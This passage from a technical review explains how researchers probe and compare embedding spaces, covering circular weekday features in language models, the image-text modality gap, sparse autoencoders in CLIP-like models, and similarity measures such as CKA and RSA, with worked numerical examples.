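This direction cannot separate Tuesday from Sunday. Another direction could give all seven days different scores, but it would not keep every day next to its neighbours. Two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle, are enough to place each day on the circle. Yet seven yes-or-no probes ("is it Monday?" and so on) would all succeed, because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. Someone who looked only at the probes' accuracy might conclude that the model had seven unrelated dimensions.

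In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and similar circles for months. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible, whereas a feature made up of latitude and longitude could be split if the two varied independently. The researchers found few other interpretable irreducible features, so it is unclear how common these exceptions are.

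Hues also form a loop. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, embedded sentences containing colour names with a text embedding model from OpenAI. When they reduced the 3,072 coordinates to three, the colours ran from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The loop was bent. The loops for days and months in Mistral 7B were bent too, though they look more like circles when drawn in two dimensions. A bent loop can be useful to a network because projecting it onto different directions can then give different functions of hue. A probe uses only part of a layout, so a colour probe can succeed even where the overall geometry of colours is weak.

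### Does the model use the property?

Lee and colleagues distinguish between a representation's formation, which probes can test, and its use, which requires an intervention. One intervention is to erase a direction. If v is a direction of length one, then

x′ = x − (x · v)v

removes the vector's score along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Erasing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the dog photo's vector (2, 1, 2), for example, gives (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose score along that direction is 0. Another intervention shifts the vector to x + αv, where α sets the size of the shift. The researcher then runs the rest of the model and compares its behaviour with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. For CLIP's final embeddings there are no later layers to run, so the behaviour to measure is which captions or images rank highest.

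If erasing a property has no measured effect, the model may still use that property, because another copy may be encoded elsewhere. A weakness of shifting is that it can create vectors that the model never produces on real inputs.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the day's representation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The models could therefore identify the day in the question from the circle alone. GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

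Even when a model answers well, it may not calculate on the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's state from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They could not reliably find a circle at the position where this addition happens until several layers later. The circle therefore seems to encode the month in the question, and later the answer, but the model uses a different structure to calculate the answer. This is evidence against Engels and colleagues' claim that circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, at least in this model.

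Vision-language models can also contain information they barely use. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* probed the image encoders of six such models with 83 images that had scored very low on a measure of one model's sensitivity to visual changes. A non-linear probe was at most 0.02 better than a linear one at detecting that an image had been altered. The researchers took this as a sign that the evidence of alteration was linearly available. If so, the failure to respond to it probably arises after the image encoder.

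### Is the property separate from others?

Suppose v is a unit vector for size and w is the unit vector that a probe uses to read brightness. Moving an embedding a distance α along v changes the brightness score by α(w · v). If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.1, the brightness score changes by a tenth of the distance moved. A low cosine isn't strong evidence of separation, because two random directions in a space with 768 coordinates typically have a cosine of only about ±0.04.

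A more informative test is to move along one direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes on the other property. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) does this for weekdays and times of day in Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move Monday's representation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between two days might represent times. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this result, but found that the shifts were small and that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar ones.

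They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's representation along the circle, up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the representation the same distance along the direction from "early" to "late" changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Weekday and time of day would be fully separate only if moving along the early–late direction also didn't change the predicted weekday.

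The positions between days on the circle seem to have little meaning. When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. They concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states. But weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous properties such as hue.

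For image encoders, the best evidence on separation comes from tests on unfamiliar combinations of properties. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on images that varied in properties such as shape, size, colour and position. The researchers trained one linear probe per property on 10% of the combinations and tested it on combinations not used in training. They also measured how well each embedding could be written as a sum of one vector per property, such as "small" plus "red" plus "square" for a small red square.

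These sums explained 40–60% of the variance in the part of the space that the probes used, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models in which the sums explained more variance also recognised new combinations more accurately. Directions for different properties had average cosines of 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder, so training had brought them closer to right angles. The paper proves that perfectly stable generalisation would require exact sums and right angles, under assumptions that include each property having only two values. Current models are well short of that, and the study did not test the effect of changing the directions.

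### Captions as axes

In a joint space, text can replace the labelled images that a probe normally needs. The vector for "a photo of a cat" already works as a probe, because its cosine with an image measures how well the two match. To get an axis for size, subtract the vector t₂ for "a photo of a small dog" from the vector t₁ for "a photo of a large dog". An image x then scores

x · (t₁ − t₂) = x · t₁ − x · t₂

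which is how much better it matches the first caption than the second. Anything that the two captions share cancels out.

The method can fail when properties occur together in the training data. Suppose most large dogs in the training photos are outdoors and most small dogs are indoors. Imagine a space with one coordinate for size and one for being outdoors, where training has placed "large dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "small dog" at (−0.8, −0.6). The difference is (1.6, 1.2), so the "size" axis also measures whether the photo was taken outdoors:

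| Photo | Position | Score on the "size" axis |
|---|---|---|
| Small dog outdoors | (−0.5, 1) | 0.4 |
| Large dog indoors | (0.5, −1) | −0.4 |

The small dog gets the higher score. On ordinary photos, where large dogs usually are outdoors, the axis would still look accurate.

Adding "indoors" to both captions may not help, because if the word adds the same vector to each caption, the subtraction cancels it. Removing the outdoor coordinate from the axis would fix this example, but only because we know which property is mixed in and where its axis lies. An "outdoors" axis made from captions could also partly measure size, so removing it would remove some information about size. A safer check is to collect photos of large and small dogs in both settings and see whether the score tracks size within each setting.

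## Do images and text share dimensions inside a joint space?

Images and text share structure in a joint space, but the tools researchers use to break embeddings into readable parts often produce separate parts for each modality. For example, a photo of a baseball game and a caption about one may activate different entries in the same dictionary of directions. Researchers disagree about whether the space itself is split this way or the method creates the split. The split matters in practice because steering an image search with the word "red" only works if a direction learned from captions also applies to photos.

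### The modality gap

The modality gap is the separation between images and text in a joint space. In 2022, Liang and colleagues showed that each modality occupies its own narrow cone.

The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a linear classifier could tell the two modalities apart perfectly. In one of these studies, a few raw coordinates accounted for most of the distance between the averages. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared cosine similarities in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learns by prediction. In all four models, the embeddings of two images or two captions were more similar on average than those of an image and a caption.

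A model can match photos to captions well despite a gap. In this exaggerated example, the first two coordinates encode content and the third encodes only the modality:

| Item | Vector | Cosine with the dog photo |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.00 |
| Car photo | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| Dog caption | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.28 |
| Car caption | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.64 |

The dog caption still scores higher than the car caption, so a search through captions alone would return the right one, but a search through photos and captions together would return the car photo first.

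Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the encoders' starting weights. An untrained network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights start with different cones.

The contrastive loss and its temperature help explain why training doesn't remove the gap. In the example, the right caption's cosine is 0.36 higher than the wrong one's. Removing the third coordinate and stretching the content to length one would close the gap and raise this difference to 1. Suppose a batch contains 32,767 wrong captions, all as unrelated to the photo as the car caption. At a temperature of 0.07, closing the gap would raise the right caption's probability from about 0.005 to 0.98, greatly reducing the loss. At 0.01, the probability is already above 0.999, so closing the gap would barely change the loss. A low temperature can therefore preserve a gap that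 existed at the start of training.

Another explanation for the gap is that captions contain less information than images. A photo may show a dog's breed, the sofa behind it and the evening light, while its caption is only "my dog". Schrodi and colleagues emphasised this imbalance in 2025, and other researchers have pointed to mismatched pairs in the training data. These explanations are compatible, since one cause could create the gap and another could maintain it.

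### What closing the gap changes

The obvious way to close the gap is to move both averages to the midpoint between them. If μ_I is the average image vector and μ_T the average text vector, each image vector x becomes

x − μ_I + (μ_I + μ_T)/2

and each text vector gets the same treatment with μ_T subtracted. In the example, the dog photo and the dog caption both move to (0.6, 0, 0). The order of the captions doesn't change, so ordinary caption search is no better than before. But the dog caption now ranks above the car photo, so search through a mixed collection improves.

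Dhimoïla and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the modality-specific part of each embedding is at right angles to the shared part, removing it leaves rankings across modalities unchanged. Real models fit this description less neatly. According to the same paper, nearly all earlier attempts to shift the averages or delete the coordinates that differ most between modalities made the embeddings worse at cross-modal tasks. Those coordinates presumably also contain some content.

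Moving the averages also leaves part of the gap in place. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the distance from each caption to its tenth-nearest image and compared it with the same distance for images. The two sets of distances still differed clearly after the shift. Photos vary in ways that captions don't, such as cropping, and a constant shift can't remove that variation. Removing it wouldn't always be desirable either, because a space that kept only the information in captions could not separate two photos with the same caption.

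### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find out what the two modalities have in common, researchers need a finer description than two averages. Many use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and its activation is the weight it receives in the sum. The version that Kaushik and colleagues use is

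z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b₀) + b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b₀

where x is the original embedding, z the list of activations and x̂ the reconstruction. Take the vector of one photo from CLIP ViT-B/16, which has 512 coordinates. The SAE

1. subtracts the learned offset b₀
2. multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc and adds b, which gives 8,192 scores, one per feature
3. sets negative scores to zero (ReLU) and keeps only the 32 largest (TopK)
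4. multiplies each of the 32 remaining activations by its feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results and b₀ to get 512 numbers again

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared reconstruction error, |x − x̂|². The loss has no term for meaning, so people name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

A vector with only three coordinates, (2, 1, 2), is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the dictionary has four directions, the offsets are zero, each score is the vector's product with the direction, and the SAE keeps two activations:

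| Direction | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 2). The squared error is 1 and the original vector's squared length is 9, so the SAE has lost a ninth of the squared length.

Other versions differ mainly in step 3. For instance, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complicated inputs can have more active features than simple ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five dictionary methods on 600,000 embeddings of photos and captions from COCO, a standard dataset. The SAEs reconstructed the embeddings best for a given number of active features, with BatchTopK slightly ahead.

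### What sparse autoencoders find in joint spaces

Papadimitriou and colleagues gave each feature a modality score:

average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A feature that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. The pattern was even stronger when features were weighted by their average activation (their "energy"). Almost all of the reconstruction therefore came from features that respond to one modality.

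Kaushik and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on CLIP embeddings of COCO and tested it on 10,000 new image-caption pairs. Of its 8,192 features, 5,364 were active for at least one image and at least one caption. This doesn't conflict with the more extreme counts, because a feature that responds to a thousand photos and a single caption counts as shared here but has a modality score close to 1.

Features for different modalities can still be related. The Bridge Score of Papadimitriou and colleagues multiplies two quantities for an image feature i and a text feature j:

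B(i, j) = average of (zᵢ for the image × zⱼ for its caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The average is high when both features are strongly active for matching pairs, and the cosine is high when their directions dᵢ and dⱼ are similar. If the average is 0.05 and the cosine is 0.6, the score is 0.03. High scores linked an image feature for surfboards to several text features for related descriptions, and a text feature for bananas to image features for bananas on tables or in people's hands. The links are therefore often many-to-many, and one-to-one matching would miss some of them.

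A feature can be active mostly for one modality even when its direction barely separates images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each feature's direction as a classifier for the two modalities. Although the features with the most energy were often excellent classifiers, many others did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The researchers attribute this to the cutoff in step 3, which means that at least part of the split between modalities comes from the SAE. Suppose a feature's score must exceed 0.30 to be among the largest, and it averages 0.31 for beach photos and 0.29 for beach captions. The feature will be active mostly for photos even though the scores barely differ.

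Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that modality-specific information is useful and that researchers should measure it instead of treating it as a flaw. Their Modality Dominance Score compares the two modalities pair by pair. For coordinate d, it averages

|image value| / (|image value| + |text value|)

over more than 10,000 pairs. They call a coordinate image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise.

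The paper describes most coordinates as cross-modal, but its deletion experiment on a CLIP model with 1,024 coordinates lists 426 as image-dominant, 554 as text-dominant and only 44 as cross-modal. Under the stated rule, a bell-shaped distribution of scores would put about 700 in the cross-modal group, so the counts are hard to reconcile with the rule. Deletion also had small effects. Image classification fell from 77.6% to 75.0% without the image-dominant coordinates, compared with 75.7% after deleting 426 at random. Text classification fell from 71.3% to 68.3% without the text-dominant coordinates, compared with 69.3% for a random set. Because these are raw coordinates, rotating the space would change their scores without changing any cosine similarity.

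The difference was larger in their test on attack images. Each image looked harmless but contained a harmful phrase, and the researchers altered it until selected coordinates of its embedding matched those of a harmless image. Matching the text-dominant coordinates cut the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, from 73% to 25%. Matching image-dominant coordinates cut it only to 63%, while matching a random selection cut it to 54%. This suggests that the text-dominant coordinates contained much of the phrase's meaning even though the phrase came from an image, so coordinates that are stronger for captions can still matter for images.

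Yan and colleagues also trained an SAE on CLIP with no more features than CLIP's embedding has coordinates. The SAE features responded to more coherent sets of inputs than the raw coordinates did, and the features' dominance scores were more evenly balanced between images and text.

Hierarchical SAEs are designed to capture broad and narrow concepts together. The Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues (2025) learns to reconstruct each embedding at several levels of sparsity, so that a short list of features gives a rough version and a longer list adds detail. This doesn't by itself make the features common to both modalities. Kaushik and colleagues classified images by comparing each one's activations with those of the candidate captions, which works only if images and captions activate some of the same features. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, accuracy was 18.5% with the Matryoshka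 SAE and 30.3% with an ordinary TopK SAE, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's own embeddings.

### Changing the autoencoder

If the split comes from the SAE, a different training loss should reduce it. Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse penalty to the reconstruction error. For an image with activations z and its caption with activations w, the penalty is λ times

√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + …

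with one term for each feature. The usual L1 penalty adds up the activations instead. Suppose there are only two features:

| Image | Caption | L1 cost | Group cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The group penalty is lower when the image and caption activate the same feature, while the L1 penalty is the same either way, so training with the group penalty favours shared features. In the full method, Kaushik and colleagues also hide the same random set of features from both members of a pair during training, which forces the SAE to represent both with the remaining features.

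On CLIP ViT-B/16, with 8,192 features and 32 active at a time, the penalty raised ImageNet accuracy from 30.3% to 35.4%, and adding the masking raised it to 37.3%. The gain was larger for music: with the LAION version of CLAP, an ordinary SAE recognised genres with 37.6% accuracy and the group-sparse version with 70.5%, close to the 71.0% of the original embeddings. Of the 12,288 features for SigLIP 2, the number that responded to both modalities rose from 3,206 to 6,972, and the number that never responded fell from 5,258 to 1,875.

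Sharing also made the features easier to name. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect blonde hair in celebrity photos, found the features that contributed most to the probe, and named each after the word or phrase with the nearest text vector. The ordinary SAE's list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". The group-sparse list included "blonde woman" and "blond girl", which pointed to a known bias in the photos, where hair colour is correlated with gender. In CLAP, strengthening a feature named "violin" in the query "A peaceful song" changed the top result to a recording with a violin in the background, then to one with a violin as the main instrument.

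Kaushik and colleagues also prove that we can always replace a completely split dictionary with one that has some shared features, provided that each image has a positive cosine with its caption. Suppose an image's direction is (1, 0) and its caption's is (0.6, 0.8). If each has its own feature, they share none. If we add a feature for (0, 1), we can write the caption as 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), so both now use the image's feature. The theorem proves only that sharing is possible, which follows almost directly from the positive cosine. Its construction can add a new feature for every pair in the data, each affected caption needs an extra active feature, and nothing ensures that the shared feature corresponds to a concept.

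Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a concept shared by images and text should have the same energy, or average squared activation, in both. They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. Equal energy is not enough to identify a shared concept, because a feature that responded to dogs in photos and cars in captions could also have equal energy in both. Their training term is stricter because it raises the product of the activations of matching images and captions.

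They first tested the method on artificial data with known features. When the shared features had the same direction in both modalities, an ordinary SAE scored 0.29 for recovering the correct pattern of activations, and theirs scored 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82. An ordinary SAE can therefore miss real shared features, and in this test the extra term did not produce false ones.

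The researchers then trained SAEs on one million embeddings from each of six models in the CLIP and SigLIP families. Most features responded to both modalities, but a few strong single-modality features accounted for much of the gap between image and text embeddings. Removing all the single-modality features merged the image and text distributions almost completely.

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that the shared features contain the entire alignment between images and text. Their own figures are less uniform:

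- Removing the single-modality features changed their retrieval measure by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model, though by at most 0.021 in the other five.
- The ratio of alignment explained by shared features to alignment explained by single-modality ones was 16.6 in the larger OpenCLIP model but only 1.5 in SigLIP 2. Taken at face value, 1.5 means that shared features explained about 60% of the alignment.
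- They ran the tests on SAE reconstructions, which had already lost between 11% and 26% of the variance in the embeddings.

The separation is still useful for editing. To search for a sapphire, someone might start with a photo of a ruby and add the text vector for "is not red but blue". The text vector also adds whatever is specific to captions, so the result resembles neither a photo nor a caption. Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the text features that are shared with images. They scored how much the result differed from real image embeddings, and the score fell from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP 2 and from 0.97 to 0.77 in CLIP. Retrieval on a fashion benchmark did not get worse.

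### Training a model with shared features

A different approach is to make the original model sparse. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) set CLIP's negative outputs to zero and increased the number of output coordinates from 768 to 55,296, then trained the model with the usual contrastive loss on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates are active for a typical input, so people can interpret them much as they interpret SAE features.

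Most of these coordinates responded to both images and text by the measure Papadimitriou and colleagues used. The training method makes this almost inevitable. If no output can be negative, an image and a caption with no active coordinate in common have a cosine of 0, the lowest possible value. To raise the cosine of a matching pair, the encoders must activate some of the same coordinates. An ordinary SAE doesn't have this constraint, because image and text features can have similar directions and still be separate dictionary entries.

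The change had little effect on classification accuracy. One sparse model scored 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same data, and its average over six classification tests was slightly higher (75.6% versus 75.1%). It was worse at retrieval, ranking the correct caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of an image, while captions in the retrieval test often mention several. The sparse model's larger output layer also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which may account for some of its accuracy.

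The researchers had trained the model themselves, so they could follow its coordinates during training. Most coordinates already responded to both images and text after 1% of training, so the shared coordinates did not form later by merging separate image and text coordinates. Their meanings were less stable, and one changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham".

Sparse CLIP shows that images and text can share interpretable dimensions without much loss of performance. It doesn't show that ordinary CLIP already has such dimensions, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings don't transfer directly to existing models.

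### One concept, two directions

The methods that encourage sharing assume that a concept has the same direction in images and text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. For each model, they trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then looked for pairs of features whose activations rose and fell together across matching images and captions.

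Even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 usually pointed in different directions. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. For policemen, the cosine was 0.50.

If two directions differ, a single feature can't reconstruct both exactly. Let ρ be the cosine between them. The best compromise is the direction halfway between, and it loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length. For baseball, that is 21%. The group penalty can nevertheless make the compromise cheaper overall. With separate features of activation z, the group cost is 2z. With the halfway direction, it is z√(1 + ρ). For a constant z, merging the features lowers the total loss once

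λ > z(1 − ρ) / (2 − √(1 + ρ))

For baseball, the right-hand side is about 0.57z. If 32 equally strong features at right angles make up a vector of length one, z is about 0.18, so the threshold for λ is about 0.10. Kaushik and colleagues used λ = 0.05. Under these simplified conditions, that value would leave the baseball features separate and merge only pairs with a cosine above about 0.8.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and matching their features afterwards. An algorithm pairs each image feature with one text feature so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then renumbers the text features to match. This doesn't change any direction. They compared the methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 with the same total number of parameters:

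| Method | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Correct caption ranked first (COCO) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching afterwards scored more than twice as high on retrieval as the next best method without increasing the reconstruction error, though the group penalty did slightly better on ImageNet. The Iso-Energy term didn't help in this comparison, which used a different kind of SAE from the one Dhimoïla and colleagues used.

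It doesn't follow that images and text have no direction in common for baseball. Let s, a and b be three directions at right angles, where s is shared, a is specific to images and b is specific to text. Suppose that

image feature = 0.76s + 0.65a

text feature = 0.76s + 0.65b

The cosine between the two features is 0.76², or about 0.58, as in CLIP. We can describe the same two vectors as two different directions for baseball, or as one shared direction plus one specific to each modality. The first description needs one active feature per item and the second needs two, so an SAE with a strict limit on active features will tend to learn the first.

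The mathematical model of Lee, Kwon and colleagues rules out the second description by assuming that a matching image and caption have exactly the same activations, with no features specific to one modality. If the directions were the same too, the average image and the average caption would coincide, so any modality gap implies different directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues allow modality-specific features, and in their model a gap can exist even if every shared concept has a single direction. Researchers could compare the two accounts by removing the modality-specific features and checking whether the remaining directions for baseball coincide. The partial overlap between the image and text directions is a property of the space, but whether they count as one dimension or two depends on the method.

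### Do the features survive retraining?

A feature that disappears when the SAE is retrained is a poor candidate for a dimension of the space. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. Even when they matched features between each pair of SAEs to maximize the average cosine between their directions, that average was only 0.16.

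The common features, such as "red" and "two women", were much more stable. The 512 features with the most energy made up about 99% of all activation, and their average cosine was 0.92. The unstable features included rare but coherent concepts, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. The features are therefore more reliable for describing the space broadly than for finding rare concepts, which is often the reason for using a large dictionary.

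Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the SAE's training mixture from five images per caption to five captions per image. This changed how many features responded to each modality, but the strongest features stayed much the same. The number of "image features" and "text features" therefore depends partly on the SAE's training data.

The size of the dictionary also affects how many features images and text appear to share. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove that, when activations are very sparse, an SAE with enough features can give every concept one direction for images and another for text. With fewer features, it has to merge directions, and it tends to merge those at small angles to each other even if they stand for different concepts. A smaller dictionary can therefore appear to have more shared features because it has merged different concepts. Kaushik and colleagues found that dictionary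 size had a modest effect on cross-modal performance. When they increased the dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 features with 32 active, ImageNet accuracy fell from 33.5% to 29.5% for an ordinary SAE and from 38.1% to 36.1% for the masked group-sparse version. These scores don't measure whether the individual features stayed the same.

Some researchers have tried to make the dictionary more stable. Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of real embeddings so that the directions vary less between random seeds. They developed the method for vision models, not joint spaces. The Iso-Energy term has a similar purpose, since it uses the match between images and captions to choose among dictionaries that reconstruct the data about equally well. However, stability alone does not show that a dictionary is right. PCA gives the same directions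 every time on the same data, even when they mix properties that people would name separately.

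## How is the similarity of two representation spaces measured?

Researchers measure the similarity of two embedding spaces by giving both models the same items and checking whether the items have the same arrangement in each. "The same arrangement" has several definitions, and two spaces can match perfectly under one and poorly under another. Many measures also give unrelated spaces scores well above zero, so a raw score means little without the score expected by chance.

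### Comparing relations among items

Coordinates are usually a poor basis for comparison. One model may output 768 numbers and another 1,024, so their vectors can't be subtracted. Even when the lengths match, models that arrange their items in the same way can use different axes, as the separately trained CLIP models did. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, mention an exception: word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", because rotating them would destroy the axes' meaning.

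*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) recommends measuring the similarity of every pair of items within each space, then comparing the two sets of results. A thousand items give 499,500 pairwise distances in each space, however many coordinates the vectors have. Rotating a space doesn't change these distances. Using them loses little information, because they determine how the items are arranged, except for rotation, reflection and shifts.

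Researchers compare an image encoder with a language model by giving photos to the encoder and the matching captions to the language model. All the measures below require known photo-caption pairs, although some methods for translating between spaces do not.

Suppose four items lie on a line in each of two spaces:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Space 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 100 |

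They have these distances:

| | AB | BC | AC | CD | BD | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Space 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 99 | 100 |

The distances have the same order in both spaces, but the longest is 7 times the shortest in space 1 and 100 times the shortest in space 2. Whether the spaces are similar depends on whether we care about the order of the distances or their ratios.

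### Five measures

In the formulas, X is a table with one row for each of the n items and one column for each coordinate of the first space, and Y is the corresponding table for the second space. Centring a table means subtracting its average row from every row. For any table M, |M| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of items in each space and correlates the two lists:

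RSA = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

The usual version of RSA correlates the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves. In the example the ranks are identical, so RSA is 1. An ordinary correlation of the distances would give 0.88.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. After centring, XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of items in the first space, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, with each treated as one long vector. An equivalent formula is

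CKA = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

With one coordinate per space, each of the three products is a single number. Centring gives −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25 for space 1, and −25.875, −24.875, −23.375 and 74.125 for space 2. CKA is then 423.9² / (28.75 × 7,329.2), or about 0.85. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from D, since CKA would be 0.99 without it.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted mix of coordinates in each space such that the two mixes correlate as strongly as possible:

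ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

CCA then finds further pairs of mixes, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, or their squares. Each space in the example has only one coordinate, so CCA gives the ordinary correlation of the positions, 0.92. Its square is 0.85, the same as CKA.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one space to fit the other and measures what is left over:

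distance = min |XQ − Y|, over all orthogonal matrices Q

A distance of 0 is a perfect match. The centred example has a distance of about 81, mostly because space 2 is much larger. If both spaces are first scaled so that |X| = |Y| = 1, the distance is 0.39, and the largest possible distance is about 1.41.

Mutual kNN compares only neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in the first space and N_Y(i) is the set in the second,

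mutual kNN = average over i of (number of items in both N_X(i) and N_Y(i)) / k

In both spaces, A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is A, C's is B and D's is C, so the score with k = 1 is 1.

### What each measure ignores

| Measure | Example score | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Ignores any change that keeps neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (ranks of Euclidean distances) | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
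| Linear CKA | 0.85 | yes | yes | no | no |
| CCA (average correlation) | 0.92 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance (centred) | 81 | yes | no | no | no |
| Mutual kNN (k = 1) | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Some of these entries depend on details of the method. Klabunde and colleagues point out that RSA's invariances depend on how it compares items. The original version correlated the coordinates of two items, which involves subtracting each vector's average coordinate. A rotation changes that average, so this version is not invariant to rotation. Shifting every vector by the same amount leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes cosines, so it can change a mutual kNN score that uses cosine similarity.

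A similarity measure can ignore too many transformations. Some measures ignore every invertible linear map because the next layer of a network can undo such a map, leaving the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to these maps. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and these directions tend to be similar in networks trained from different random starts. A measure that ignores linear maps discards this information. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common training step, applies an invertible linear map that does change a network's behaviour.

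Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every space whose vectors have as many independent coordinates as there are items. With that many coordinates, some linear map turns any such space exactly into any other. For the same reason, a probe can fit coin-flip labels for 500 images with 768 coordinates. In their experiments, CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, but the CCA measures could not do so reliably.

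### Why wide vectors raise CKA

If two spaces contain only independent random numbers, their true similarity is zero, but their centered kernel alignment (CKA) on a finite sample is positive. This error makes models with longer vectors look more alike, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls it the width confounder.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let each space have d independent coordinates that follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

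1. XᵀY, divided by n − 1, is a table of d² sample covariances between a coordinate of X and a coordinate of Y. The true covariances are all 0, but each estimate has an average square of 1/(n − 1). The squares therefore add up to d²/(n − 1) on average, as Gröger and colleagues prove.
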